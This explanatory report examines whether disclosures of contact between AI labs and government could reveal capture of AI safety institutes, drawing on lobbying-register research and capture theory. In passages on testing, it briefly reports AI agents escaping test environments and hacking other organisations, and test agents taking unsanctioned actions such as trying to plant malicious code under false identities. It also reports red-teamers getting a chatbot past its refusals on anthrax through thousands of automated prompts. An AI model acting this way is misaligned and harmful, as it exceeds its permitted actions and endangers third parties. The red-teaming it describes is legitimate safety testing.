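# Which disclosures of contact between AI labs and government would reveal capture of AI safety institutes

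## AI safety institutes, the labs they test and what capture would mean

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models. Its staff look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those abilities. The United Kingdom announced its institute in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. The companies that develop the models, usually called labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An institute can do little without the labs, because they hold the models and much of the expertise that testing requires.

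That dependence raises an old worry, which economists and political scientists call capture: an industry steers a public body's decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. Whether outsiders could tell that a lab had captured an institute depends on what governments publish about contact between the two, and on what counts as capture, which is not obvious.

### Who can compel a lab

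UK AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), is a research organisation inside the government. It says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release, but it has no right to that access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The big labs have mostly cooperated so far. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were all giving the institute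 their recent core models before deployment. However, access lapsed for 17 days that autumn after the White House asked labs to hold new models back.

The law may change. In October 2026 ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the new clause as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Much will depend on secondary legislation that is still to come.

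The American counterpart is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in the Commerce Department. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It too relies on labs that volunteer. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

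American labs also deal with the government through the national security agencies. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of how well models can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating labs for up to 30 days with each such model before its first release to selected partners. The Federation objects that no outsider can catch an error. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing in August but had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

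The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a different sort of body because it can punish companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from makers of general-purpose models, and a company that fails to answer, or answers misleadingly, faces a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as the power on which the others rest. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office, if the answers are inadequate, to evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts to do it, and request access, including to source code. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

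The Commission began by writing to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. In early December it was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some lawyers doubt that the law covers a lab's internal testing, since it exempts research.

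The AI Office's legal power over the labs has not made their relationship distant. The European Commission reports that the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with the labs in the year before its enforcement powers began, and an official quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* wants the "constructive dialogue" to continue. A lab might want to influence the AI Office's decision to open an investigation, or the size of a fine. UK AISI and CAISI cannot impose fines, so a lab would instead have to influence the choice of tests, the findings, the wording of a report or its release date.

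### The course of an ordinary test

Testing starts with an agreement between the institute and the lab. In August 2024 the US institute, under its original name, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Any such agreement has to settle which model the testers get, how early, for how long, under what secrecy and how deeply they can examine it. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends three standard terms for the depth of access. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer would. With white-box access they can examine the model's internals, and grey-box access lies between the two.

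Then people at the lab have to make the access work. In July 2026 UK AISI ran hacking tests on agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek, the testers wanted to see the most the models could do, so they opened a connection to the internet and disabled the labs' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally catch hacking requests. An outside body probably could not disable those classifiers without the lab's help. Across 122 runs the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a real open-source project using false online identities. After a result like that, the institute needs to talk to the lab quickly.

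*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, gives the best public description of the testing. The reporter watched four experts at UK AISI try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused at first but complied after they sent it thousands of automated prompts. The same team, called a red team because it plays the attacker, broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. After a test, the institute shares its findings with the developers, who "try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the team. Testing one model can therefore involve several rounds of contact, each useful to the public. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the purpose was to work directly with developers,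 find vulnerabilities and fix them before the systems are in wide use.

The report comes last, if there is one. UK AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, but the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. A lab can have good reasons for wanting to see a draft, since the testers may have misread a result or the text may describe an attack that still works. This is also a natural time for a change request, in which a lab asks an institute to alter a test, a finding, the wording of a report or its publication date. A request to wait two weeks while the lab finishes patching a flaw might be responsible, or it might come from a lab that wants a quiet product launch. The number of emails and meetings would be the same in both cases, so one can learn little about capture from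 a count of contacts alone.

The labs partly decide how much UK AISI sees, and the institute cannot compel them to share more. The New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained, while the institute advertises "privileged access to their development approaches" on its website. Both may be true of different labs or at different times.

### What would count as capture

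The economist George Stigler made the theory of capture famous in 1971, when he wrote that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", a line that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes in a discussion of AI. He was thinking of established firms that want strict rules, such as a licence newcomers can't afford, to keep competitors out. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the literature separated a narrow meaning, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency in charge of it, from a broad one, in which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". The broad meaning is too broad for judging an institute, because it would include a lab correcting a wrong number in a draft report, which benefits the public.

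*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, defines capture as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Carpenter thought scholars diagnosed capture too readily, and his own chapter set a three-part standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture has to state what the public interest is, in a form that others can dispute. They also have to show that policy shifted away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intentionally acted to bring about that shift.

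In a hypothetical case, an institute's testers break a model's safeguards in six hours and say so in their draft, but the published report describes the safeguards as "strong, with room for improvement".

The institute's own mission can serve as the standard for the public interest. UK AISI exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks so that they can keep the public safe, and a report that hides a six-hour break-in fails at that. AI policy as a whole has no such clear standard. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) reports 14 distinct goals that experts gave when asked what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve. To show the shift, one needs the draft, the published text and some reason to think that the change was not an honest correction. To show action and intent, one needs the lab's request and the argument that came with it.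 Only the mission and the final report would normally be public.

Capture requires industry action, which also rules out much that looks bad. Critics told the Associated Press that, because CAISSI's staff answer to the White House, its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry. They may be right, but the reported facts concern what the White House did, and political pressure on a testing body is a separate problem unless a lab turns out to be behind it. In the same story, OpenAI supports the centre and asks policymakers to give it more money. This is industry action, but it is not capture without a shift away from the public interest.

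Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture by how much damage it does. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public still benefits from it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new agency in place of the old one. For a testing body, the comparison is with having no institute. Suppose a lab persuades an institute to hold back a critical report until a month after the model's release. Users get the warning a month late, but they still get it, so the capture is weak. Now suppose the institute routinely softens its findings, and ministers and hospitals start to rely on favourable results that they would have treated with suspicion had they come from the lab itself. The institute then does more harm than having no institute would, so the capture is strong.

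Cultural capture works through shared background, status and ways of thinking, with no bargain or pressure. James Kwak described it in a chapter of the same book, with financial regulators as the main example. At an institute, the testers, many of whom may have come from the labs, might never test for a dangerous ability because they share the labs' view that the risk is far-fetched. No lab would have asked for anything, so there would be no request to disclose. Carpenter's standard fits such cases badly because proof of intent will usually be missing even where the shift is real. Wei and colleagues call cultural capture "less clear-cut" than other kinds of influence and include cases where an industry merely takes advantage of existing social ties. Their own definition requires a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it, but not intent.

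These examples all involve leniency, but Stigler's original worry applies here too. A large lab could press an institute to adopt tests so expensive that small competitors cannot pass them, and the institute would appear tough. Only three of the interviewees in the study by Wei and colleagues raised the use of AI policy to hold back competitors, and one of them thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most feared weak rules or none at all. Still, a disclosure system designed to detect only softened findings would miss capture that makes tests harder to pass.

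### How labs might exert influence

In an early study of these channels, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with experts in the United States. They excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of ways to influence policy, could add to it, and then picked the ones they thought mattered most for AI. The table below lists the channels that came up most often. The examples in its right-hand column are invented to show what each channel might mean at a testing body.

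| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | What it could look like at an institute |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | A lab proposes the measure of safety that the institute then adopts |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with the institute's leaders |
| Academic capture | 10 | The professors whom the institute consults depend on lab money or computing power |
| Information management | 9 | A lab answers questions slowly, or passes on only its favourable results |
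| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Testers defer to the people who "actually build" the models |
| Media capture | 7 | Friendly coverage shapes which risks ministers ask about |

Interviews suit the subject because most communication between companies and officials never becomes public, and people close to it can describe what a list of meetings leaves out. One former congressional staffer said that companies "prefer to have fights in the … technical weeds", where they know more than anyone they are arguing with. The staffer was talking about Congress, but practically all of an institute's work is technical.

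The counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because they record only the number of interviews in which experts, after a prompt, treated a channel as important. They don't measure how often labs use the channel or whether any decision changed as a result. Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. The interviews date from early 2024, when UK AISI was a few months old and nobody was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. The experts were talking mainly about legislators, and none of them suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak had described in finance. That is mildly reassuring about early 2024 but has little bearing on a body that recruits from the labs.

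Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, compiled a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from the literature and media reports. They then found 249 cases of these patterns in 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France between 2023 and 2025. The most common cases fell into what they call narrative capture, dominated by claims such as "regulation stifles innovation", and elusion of law, which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The study also describes lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and researchers, political donations, officials who own shares in the companies they regulate, and former policymakers who go to work for AI companies.

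This shows how many forms of influence journalists had already noticed, and it gives later researchers a list to check against. It cannot show how common each form is, because reporters write about what they can see, which at a summit is speeches rather than test plans. A case that fits a pattern also doesn't prove that a public body changed course. Some of the cases would fail Carpenter's standard outright, such as a company breaking copyright law, which is wrong but does not in itself steer a regulator.

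Both studies put the framing of the debate at or near the top, although they use very different methods. This makes disclosure rules hard to design, because a lab can change what an institute thinks worth testing without asking for a particular decision, and the existing tools mostly cover identifiable contacts. A lobbying register is a public list of those who lobby government, with varying detail about their clients, targets and aims. Wei and colleagues cite one count which found that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In a meeting disclosure, officials publish whom they met and when, often with a few words on the subject. Wei and colleagues cite another count which found that 77% of the registered meetings senior European Commission figures held on AI in 2023 were with industry. A freedom of information request is a legal demand by a member of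 the public for documents held by a public body. It can reach emails and drafts that appear in neither the register nor the meeting disclosures, unless the body can claim an exemption such as commercial confidentiality or national security.

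## Whether lobbying registers and meeting disclosures changed behaviour or policy

A test of whether a disclosure rule works would compare the decisions officials made before and after it came in, ideally with a similar place that had no such rule as a control. Much of the research on lobbying instead uses the register as a source of data, as in the count of senior Commission figures' meetings on AI, most of which were with industry. That count shows access to officials, but not whether industry would have had more meetings, or got more out of them, if nobody had published the list.

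*Aiding empirical research on the commercial determinants of health*, a review of datasets and methods for studying lobbying, found that researchers mostly measure lobbying by registrations or spending, because governments publish those. Studies of meetings mainly covered which groups got them and what kinds of lobbyist could gain access. Only a report by the research group InfluenceMap covered what the meetings were about and which side the lobbyist took, and it got that information from sources other than meeting records.

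A few studies come closer to evaluating the rules themselves. They measure what a register misses, how people respond to it, or how well it is designed. None compares policy decisions before and after a register took effect, whether in Ireland, Canada, Chile, the EU, the American states or anywhere else.

### Lobbying that stays off the register

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, people have to register as lobbyists only if a client pays them, they contact covered officials more than once, and lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they spend on that client. They count their own hours, and nobody checks them. The Government Accountability Office audits filed reports but is not required to look for people who never filed one.

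Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, joined the law firm Alston and Bird as a "policy advisor" in 2004 and did not register as a lobbyist. The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million that year to $6.6 million the next. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) examines whether there was a wider pattern. It uses congressional payroll records and career biographies to identify former members of Congress and former staff (except the most junior) who joined lobbying firms without registering. It then tracks how a firm's lobbying revenue changed when such a person arrived or left. The main sample covers 129 firms that averaged at least ten registered lobbyists, with data for each six-month period from 1998 to 2012. Twenty-eight of these firms employed a total of 43 unregistered former officials.

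Each unregistered hire raised a lobbying firm's revenue by roughly 10 to 20%. The figure depends on how one accounts for the general boom in lobbying over those years. The baseline estimate is 22%, and comparing revenue one year apart gives 12%. The money came mainly from new clients, not from higher bills for old ones. d'Este and colleagues calculate that a registered lobbyist of median skill has the same effect. Either the unregistered people were extraordinarily good at lobbying while spending less than a fifth of their time on it, or many of them ignored that threshold for registering.

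The main threat to this inference is that a firm may hire a former official because its business is already growing. Several checks make that less likely. Revenue was fairly flat before the person arrived and then jumped. Firms did not take on more registered lobbyists at the same time, as one would expect in a general expansion, and revenue did not jump comparably when they hired other unregistered staff with no background in Congress. But a firm could still recruit one well-known person for a contract it already expects to win. The sample is also small, with 47 moves in or out of firms behind the main result. Finally, revenue measures what clients were willing to pay for rather than the influence they got, and they may have overpaid.

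The timing also suggests that people were avoiding the register. Large firms employed hardly any of these people before 2005, and the number climbed steeply from 2007, the year Congress barred its former members and staff from lobbying for a year or two after they left. The law gave people more reason to stay off the register, so more of them may have done so. The company that supplied the career data was founded only in 2006 and might have missed earlier cases, so the researchers searched by hand for about 300 staff who had left Congress between 2004 and 2007. They found very few at lobbying firms. Avoidance is therefore a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not estimate the effect of the 2007 law, and political control of Washington changed in the same period.

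Unregistered former officials accounted for only about $149 million over the whole period, or 1.8% of the large firms' lobbying revenue. That is a lower bound, because it leaves out companies' own staff, think tanks and consultancies that never file. *Opaque* (McKay and Wozniak, 2020) cites a much higher estimate, by political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas, that 52% of federal lobbying goes unregistered. Either way, a threshold based on hours would suit an AI safety institute badly, because one short call about the wording of a finding could matter more than a month of routine technical exchange.

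### How officials and citizens respond

A register might still help by making officials more careful about whom they deal with. Fitzpatrick and Coen (2025), in *How do policy-makers engage with lobbying registers?*, surveyed elected and unelected officials in Ireland and France, whose registers date from 2015 and 2016 and are about equally strict. Among the 417 respondents, 66% of unelected officials and 57% of elected ones had looked at their national register at least once. Most of those who used it did so once or twice a year, and only two people said they looked every week.

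Asked how they used the register, 27% of respondents said they had looked up a group that had contacted them, 18% wanted to see which colleagues had been lobbied, and 16% wanted to see which issues were attracting lobbyists. Another 57% had used it for none of these purposes. Only a handful reported the sort of caution that advocates of disclosure hope for, writing in that they checked whether an entry naming them was accurate or consulted the register after a call from a journalist or a freedom of information request.

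The survey also asked how likely officials were to deal with a group that had broken the lobbying rules. Irish officials were more likely to do so than French officials, by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale, whether the group had useful information, was politically important or had usually complied in the past. Fitzpatrick and Coen suggest that the French state relies less on outside groups for information and can therefore turn them away more easily. If they are right, informal enforcement will be weak wherever officials need the groups they are supposed to shun. For example, UK AISI would find it hard to refuse to speak to OpenAI over a missing form when it wants early access to OpenAI's next model.

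The survey's response rate was 12.4% in Ireland and 6.1% in France, and officials interested in the register were probably more likely to answer. The answers are self-reports, and those about rule-breakers concern hypothetical situations. Nobody asked officials the same questions before the registers existed, so the survey can't show that disclosure changed their behaviour.

In *Lobbying transparency and attitudes towards interest groups*, Crepaz (2024) randomly assigned 569 members of the public in Ireland to read one of three texts. One group read about a cultural event. The other two read a mock newspaper article about lobbying, with a table modelled on the Irish register. One version of the table named organisations and gave the number of lobbyists they employed and meetings they had held. The other also gave the officials they had met and how much they had spent. Everyone then rated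 business groups and non-governmental organisations on trust and corruption.

Neither version changed average trust or perceived corruption, although Crepaz had predicted that both would improve. The main threat to this result is that the comparison group read nothing about lobbying. Being reminded that lobbying goes on may lower trust while seeing it in the open raises it, and the two effects could cancel out. The ratings were also rather noisy, particularly for trust in business groups. Crepaz mentions an earlier study by Direnç Kanol in which people who knew that lobbying was strictly regulated reported more trust in government. That finding is about knowing that a rule exists, though, rather than reading what companies disclose under it.

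Trust is an odd measure of whether a disclosure rule works, because a register that exposed real capture should lower trust in the groups involved, and a register would have failed if it reassured everybody while capture continued. Crepaz deliberately kept the mock entries neutral, with similar numbers of meetings for business and for campaigners, so they contained nothing alarming.

### What the registers contain

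Comparisons between countries mostly score registers on their design. Lacy-Nichols, Baradar and colleagues (2025), in *Lobbying in the Shadows*, started from surveys covering 128 countries, found 28 with an online register, and checked each against 50 indicators. No country met all 50. Registers did best on scope and worst on the revolving door and on money. These weaknesses make an ordinary register less useful for watching AI labs, because jobs and money are two of the more obvious ways for a lab to gain influence over an institute's staff.

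The same researchers tested all 28 registers by searching for two tobacco companies, Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco. They found at least one of the companies, or a subsidiary, in 14. In the remaining 14 countries, the companies may not have lobbied or may have lobbied without being recorded, and it is impossible to tell which from the registers. Lacy-Nichols and colleagues recommend Canada's register for ease of use and those of Chile, Ireland and Scotland for their logs of individual contacts.

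*Mapping and Analysing Lobbying Registers* (Katsaitis, 2024), a review for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that works on democracy, reached similar conclusions. Katsaitis scored 16 registers on 18 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether registration is compulsory and whether the register lists meetings with ministers. The registers ranged from 10 registered lobbyists in Poland and 13 in Greece to more than 12,000 in the EU, largely because some laws define lobbying very narrowly. No register tracked lobbying on a particular piece of legislation through the whole policymaking process, and few gave enough detail to show whether a lobbyist used to hold public office. Katsaitis warns that a poor register can create "a false sense of security" and let companies present registration itself as good conduct. The warning seems right, but Katsaitis argues for it rather than demonstrating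 it. He describes the review as an assessment of performance, but a register could meet all 18 criteria without having changed any decisions.

McKay and Wozniak compared two official sources in the United Kingdom. The British register covers only consultant lobbyists and their clients, while departments separately publish lists of the outside groups that ministers meet. Over the same four quarters, about 29% of the clients in the register also appeared in the meeting lists, but fewer than 4% of the groups in the meeting lists appeared in the register. This doesn't mean that anyone broke the law, because a company that sends its own staff to see a minister has no duty to register. The government estimated that leaving out such in-house lobbyists would leave 85% of lobbying unreported.

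The meeting lists were broader but gave little detail. Among more than 72,000 meetings, over 2,500 entries gave the purpose as a "general discussion", and another 2,500 or so were "introductory". Researchers can't use such entries to tell whether ministers changed their minds after meeting a company. The poor quality of the records is partly why so little is known about their effects.

### A model in which knowing about contact is enough

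Theory can at least make predictions about policy. Zerbini (2026), in *The Case for Lobbying Transparency*, models a politician, a voter and an interest group, on the following premises:

1. There are two possible policies, 0 and 1, and only one of them is right. Everyone believes beforehand that it is probably 1, with a probability *p* above one half.
2. A competent politician knows which policy is right. An incompetent one gets a hint that is correct with probability *q*, which is higher than *p* but less than one. The voter doesn't know which kind of politician she has.
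3. The politician wants to choose the right policy and also wants to win re-election, though he cares somewhat less about the second.
4. The interest group wants policy 0 regardless of the truth. It sometimes gets access to the politician, and then it lobbies by providing a study. It can slant the design of the study but cannot hide or falsify the result.
5. The voter sees which policy the politician chose but not whether it was right. If there is a register, she also sees whether the group lobbied him. She then keeps him or replaces him with a challenger.

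Competent politicians choose the right policy, which is usually policy 1, so choosing it looks competent. This tempts an incompetent politician whom nobody has lobbied to choose policy 1 even when his hint points to policy 0, which economists call pandering. Lobbying has the opposite effect and leads him to choose policy 0 too often. Without a register, the voter can't tell which distortion is present and has to apply the same rule to both.

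With a lobbying register, the voter can use two re-election rules, depending on whether the group lobbied. If it did, she re-elects the politician only if he chose policy 1. He now loses his job if he gives the group what it wants, so under some conditions the group has to offer him a more informative study to persuade him. If nobody lobbied, the voter is more willing to re-elect a politician who chose policy 0, which reduces pandering.

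Zerbini illustrates the model with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.7. A competent politician then chooses 0 with probability 0.4, while an incompetent one gets a hint of 0 with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. With a register and no lobbying, the incompetent politician panders by ignoring about 13% of his hints of 0, just enough to lower his probability of choosing 0 to 0.4. Without a register, he ignores all of them if lobbying is common enough. Overall, the politician chooses the right policy more often with a register.

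In the model, content-level disclosure has no effect beyond that of disclosing the contact itself. It would publish what the lobbyist argued, including the result of the group's study. But a voter who knows about the lobbying already rewards the politician for choosing 1, and the study gives her no reason to stop. In a version with two groups that want opposite things, she does need to know which group lobbied.

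Zerbini cites several older theoretical papers, including Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), showing that more transparency can leave voters worse off once politicians adapt to it. In Prat's paper, the harm comes from observing what officials do, because an official who is watched may act as people expect a competent person to act and disregard what he privately knows.

Something similar happens in Zerbini's own model when the voter has a chance of finding out, before the election, whether the policy was right. If that chance is above a threshold, pandering disappears and the register becomes redundant. Below the threshold, raising the chance makes policy worse, because a politician who is less inclined to pander towards 1 is easier to persuade to choose 0. With the same values of *p* and *q*, and a politician who cares half as much about re-election as about the right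 policy, the threshold in Zerbini's formula is about 46%. With a register, a voter who has a 30% chance of learning the truth would therefore get worse policy than one who has no chance.

### Which assumptions hold at a testing institute

The most important difference between Zerbini's politician and an institute is that the institute talks to the lab during every test. In the model, a register helps because lobbying is uncertain. As lobbying becomes certain, the voter already behaves as if it had happened, and the register adds nothing. A list of meetings between UK AISI's testers and Anthropic's engineers would add almost nothing for the same reason. The bare fact of a meeting would be informative if it fell outside the normal course of a test, for example if a lab's chief executive saw the responsible minister two days before a report came out.

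The result that content doesn't matter is also fragile, because it relies on the voter knowing which way the group is pushing and having only one decision to make. A lab's requests can help or harm the public, and can push for harsher or softer tests. Someone reading a test report is deciding whether to believe it, rather than whether to re-elect the tester, and it helps a great deal to see what the lab asked the institute to change.

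Safety institutes also don't face elections. A minister can replace the head of an institute, but can ask what happened without needing a public register. Everyone else has to work through Parliament or the press, which is slower and less certain than a vote. Testers do have careers to think about, but the employer they hope to impress may be a lab. In Zerbini's main model, the interest group can offer the politician only information. An extension adds payments, and a register still helps voters there, but only under certain conditions.

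A tester who cares only about getting the answer right is closer to the official in a 2022 paper by Clement Minaudier, which Zerbini also discusses. That official already wants what is best for the voter, and publishing his private information backfires because it helps the interest group persuade him. This is a decent argument for keeping an institute's preliminary findings confidential while the lab can still tailor its case to them, but a much weaker one for keeping their exchange secret after the report is out.

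Zerbini's point about consequences applies better here. Outside researchers can attack the safeguards of a publicly released model and may discover that a favourable report was wrong, but nobody outside can check a classified assessment of hacking ability or a model that only a few partners can use. Records of contact are therefore most useful where the results stay secret, which is also where governments have the best excuse for withholding them. Zerbini's model also assumes that the register captures all lobbying, and the American evidence on unregistered former officials gives little reason to expect that.

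### The missing comparison

Researchers could properly test the effect of lobbying registers by comparing countries that adopted one early with similar countries that adopted one late. McKay and Wozniak count five national or supranational jurisdictions that required some disclosure of lobbying in 2000, and 13 more countries that introduced rules between 2001 and 2017. But a register creates the record of contacts, so there is usually no equivalent record from the years before it. Researchers would also need a measure of policy that doesn't depend on the register, such as how often a regulator's final decision was weaker than its staff had recommended.

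These studies contain no evidence on whether disclosure changed policy. Their evidence about behaviour is mostly about avoidance in Washington and occasional background checks in Dublin and Paris, and neither finding comes from comparing behaviour before and after disclosure began. The most important question for an AI safety institute is whether officials refuse a company's request, or companies refrain from making it, when they know it will become public. None of these studies examined that question or looked at a public body that tests products.

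It would be hard to show statistically whether disclosure changed behaviour or policy at AI safety institutes, because there are only a few large labs and an institute may publish only a handful of reports on their models in a year. Better evidence is likely to come from individual cases in which documents showed what a company asked a public body for and what it got.

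## Which records have exposed undue influence over public bodies

Most of the famous cases of undue influence over a public body were exposed by records that nobody meant to publish, such as secret recordings, company emails and a prosecutors' memo. Researchers have learned a lot from published meeting logs about who gets access to officials, but much less about what the visitors gained. It helps to ask of each case what the public could already see, which record exposed the influence, and whether a list of meetings would have shown it.

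### What researchers have learned from published logs

The Volcker Rule, a section of the 2010 American banking reform known as the Dodd-Frank Act, limits banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Congress left many of the definitions to regulators. Five agencies voluntarily published logs of their meetings about the rule from the months before they proposed a text, when American regulators don't normally have to disclose such contacts.

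Krawiec (2013) used these logs in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* to count contacts between July 2010 and October 2011. Banks and other financial institutions had 351, their law firms had 35, and trade associations and lobbyists had 32, which together made up 93% of the total. Unions, campaigners and research groups had 19. Paul Volcker, who devised the rule, and the two senators who sponsored it had most of the remaining 12. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, nearly as many as the 31 held by all those who might have argued against the industry.

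The count exaggerates how often officials met bankers, because a joint meeting counts once for every organisation that attended. It also exaggerates contact with the other side, since four of the five contacts that unions and campaigners had with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were a single meeting. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule*, an article on the final version, counted at least 111 meetings with Wall Street groups and 18 with groups that wanted a strong rule. That ratio is about six to one, compared with more than thirteen to one in Krawiec's figures, which cover a different period. The magazine, which sympathised with the reformers, judged that they had made a real difference despite being outnumbered, an outcome that the meeting count alone would not have suggested.

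The logs varied in detail. Some entries recorded only that the parties had discussed the Volcker Rule. The Federal Reserve's were the fullest, and one from January 2012 recorded the American Bankers Association's worry that some banks could not comply by the deadline. Krawiec filled some of the gaps with letters that the same organisations had sent to regulators. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks, so they might have welcomed the rule, but in their letters and meetings they mostly asked for a narrow reading of it. Krawiec and Liu (2015), in *The Volcker Rule*, later found that much of the lobbying concerned the exemption for market making, in which a bank holds securities so that it can trade with customers. This detail is useful in a log because it shows outsiders which clause to watch. But it is evidence of unequal access, and Krawiec says explicitly that it does not establish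 whether the lobbying influenced the rule.

Comparing the officials' text from before and after the meetings gives better evidence of influence. Haeder and Yackee (2015) did this in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, using rules reviewed by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The office reviews important regulations before agencies issue them, and since 1993 it has had to log its meetings with outsiders about them and make public any papers the outsiders hand over. Of the 1,526 final rules it reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011, outsiders had lobbied the office on 126. For the 119 of these with usable data, Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much the text changed between the agency's draft and the published rule. The median change was 11%, and the range was 1% to 86%.

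Rules changed more when more groups lobbied. Each additional group was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each meeting attended only by industry with 2.3 points more. Haeder and Yackee found no statistically significant relationship for meetings attended only by public interest groups, and concluded that these groups seem to lack the same influence. Their results give that conclusion weak support, because the estimate for public interest groups was larger than the one for industry, at 5.0 points. With a standard error of 3.3, it was too imprecise to rule out either zero or an effect as large as industry's.

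There are two other reasons not to read the study as evidence of capture. Lobbyists may choose rules that were likely to change anyway. Haeder and Yackee use a statistical correction for this, but they accept that the association may not be causal. The software also measures only how much the text changed, not whether the change helped industry, the public or both.

One example is more informative than the averages. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had drafted a rule to end the use of ozone-depleting substances in certain inhalers. In a paper given to the White House, lobbyists asked for a later effective date for a widely used asthma drug. The published rule gave that drug another year, and no public interest group had lobbied on the rule. An outsider can reconstruct this because the log, the request and both versions of the text survive. But the extra year may have been good for patients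 who needed time to switch, so the documents show that a concession followed a request but not whether the public lost.

Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the President's Friends*, used share prices to measure the value of access to federal officials. They searched White House visitor logs for 2009 to 2015 and found 2,401 meetings between senior federal officials and executives of large and medium-sized listed companies. From the day before a meeting to ten days after it, the company's shares rose by 0.38% more than expected from market movements. The excess gain was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Barack Obama's presidential campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27% for the rest.

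Executives might visit the White House just when their companies have good news coming, which would produce the same pattern. Brown and Huang therefore also looked at Donald Trump's unexpected victory in 2016, which sharply reduced the value of access to Obama's officials. Over the next three days, shares in companies with that access did about 0.7% worse than shares in similar companies. After their meetings, companies with access also won more government contracts than matched companies without it, and there was some evidence that regulators treated them more favourably.

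This is decent evidence that access is valuable to companies, but it is not evidence of capture. A company can win a contract because it explained a good product well, and the study did not measure whether the public lost out. Share prices also rose around the release of the visitor logs, especially for visits the press had not reported, so investors treated the mere fact of a visit as news. That supports publishing even bare lists of visits. But a White House visit is unusual for most companies, unlike a lab's contact with an institute that is testing its model.

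### A supervisor who wanted a softer finding

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks and stations examiners inside them. In late 2011 it sent Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with long compliance experience, to Goldman Sachs, where she assessed whether the bank had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that it did not. In May 2012 Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, spent 40 minutes trying to change her mind, and a week later he fired her. Segarra secretly recorded both the meeting and her firing. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life based an investigation on her recordings, which ran to about 46 hours.

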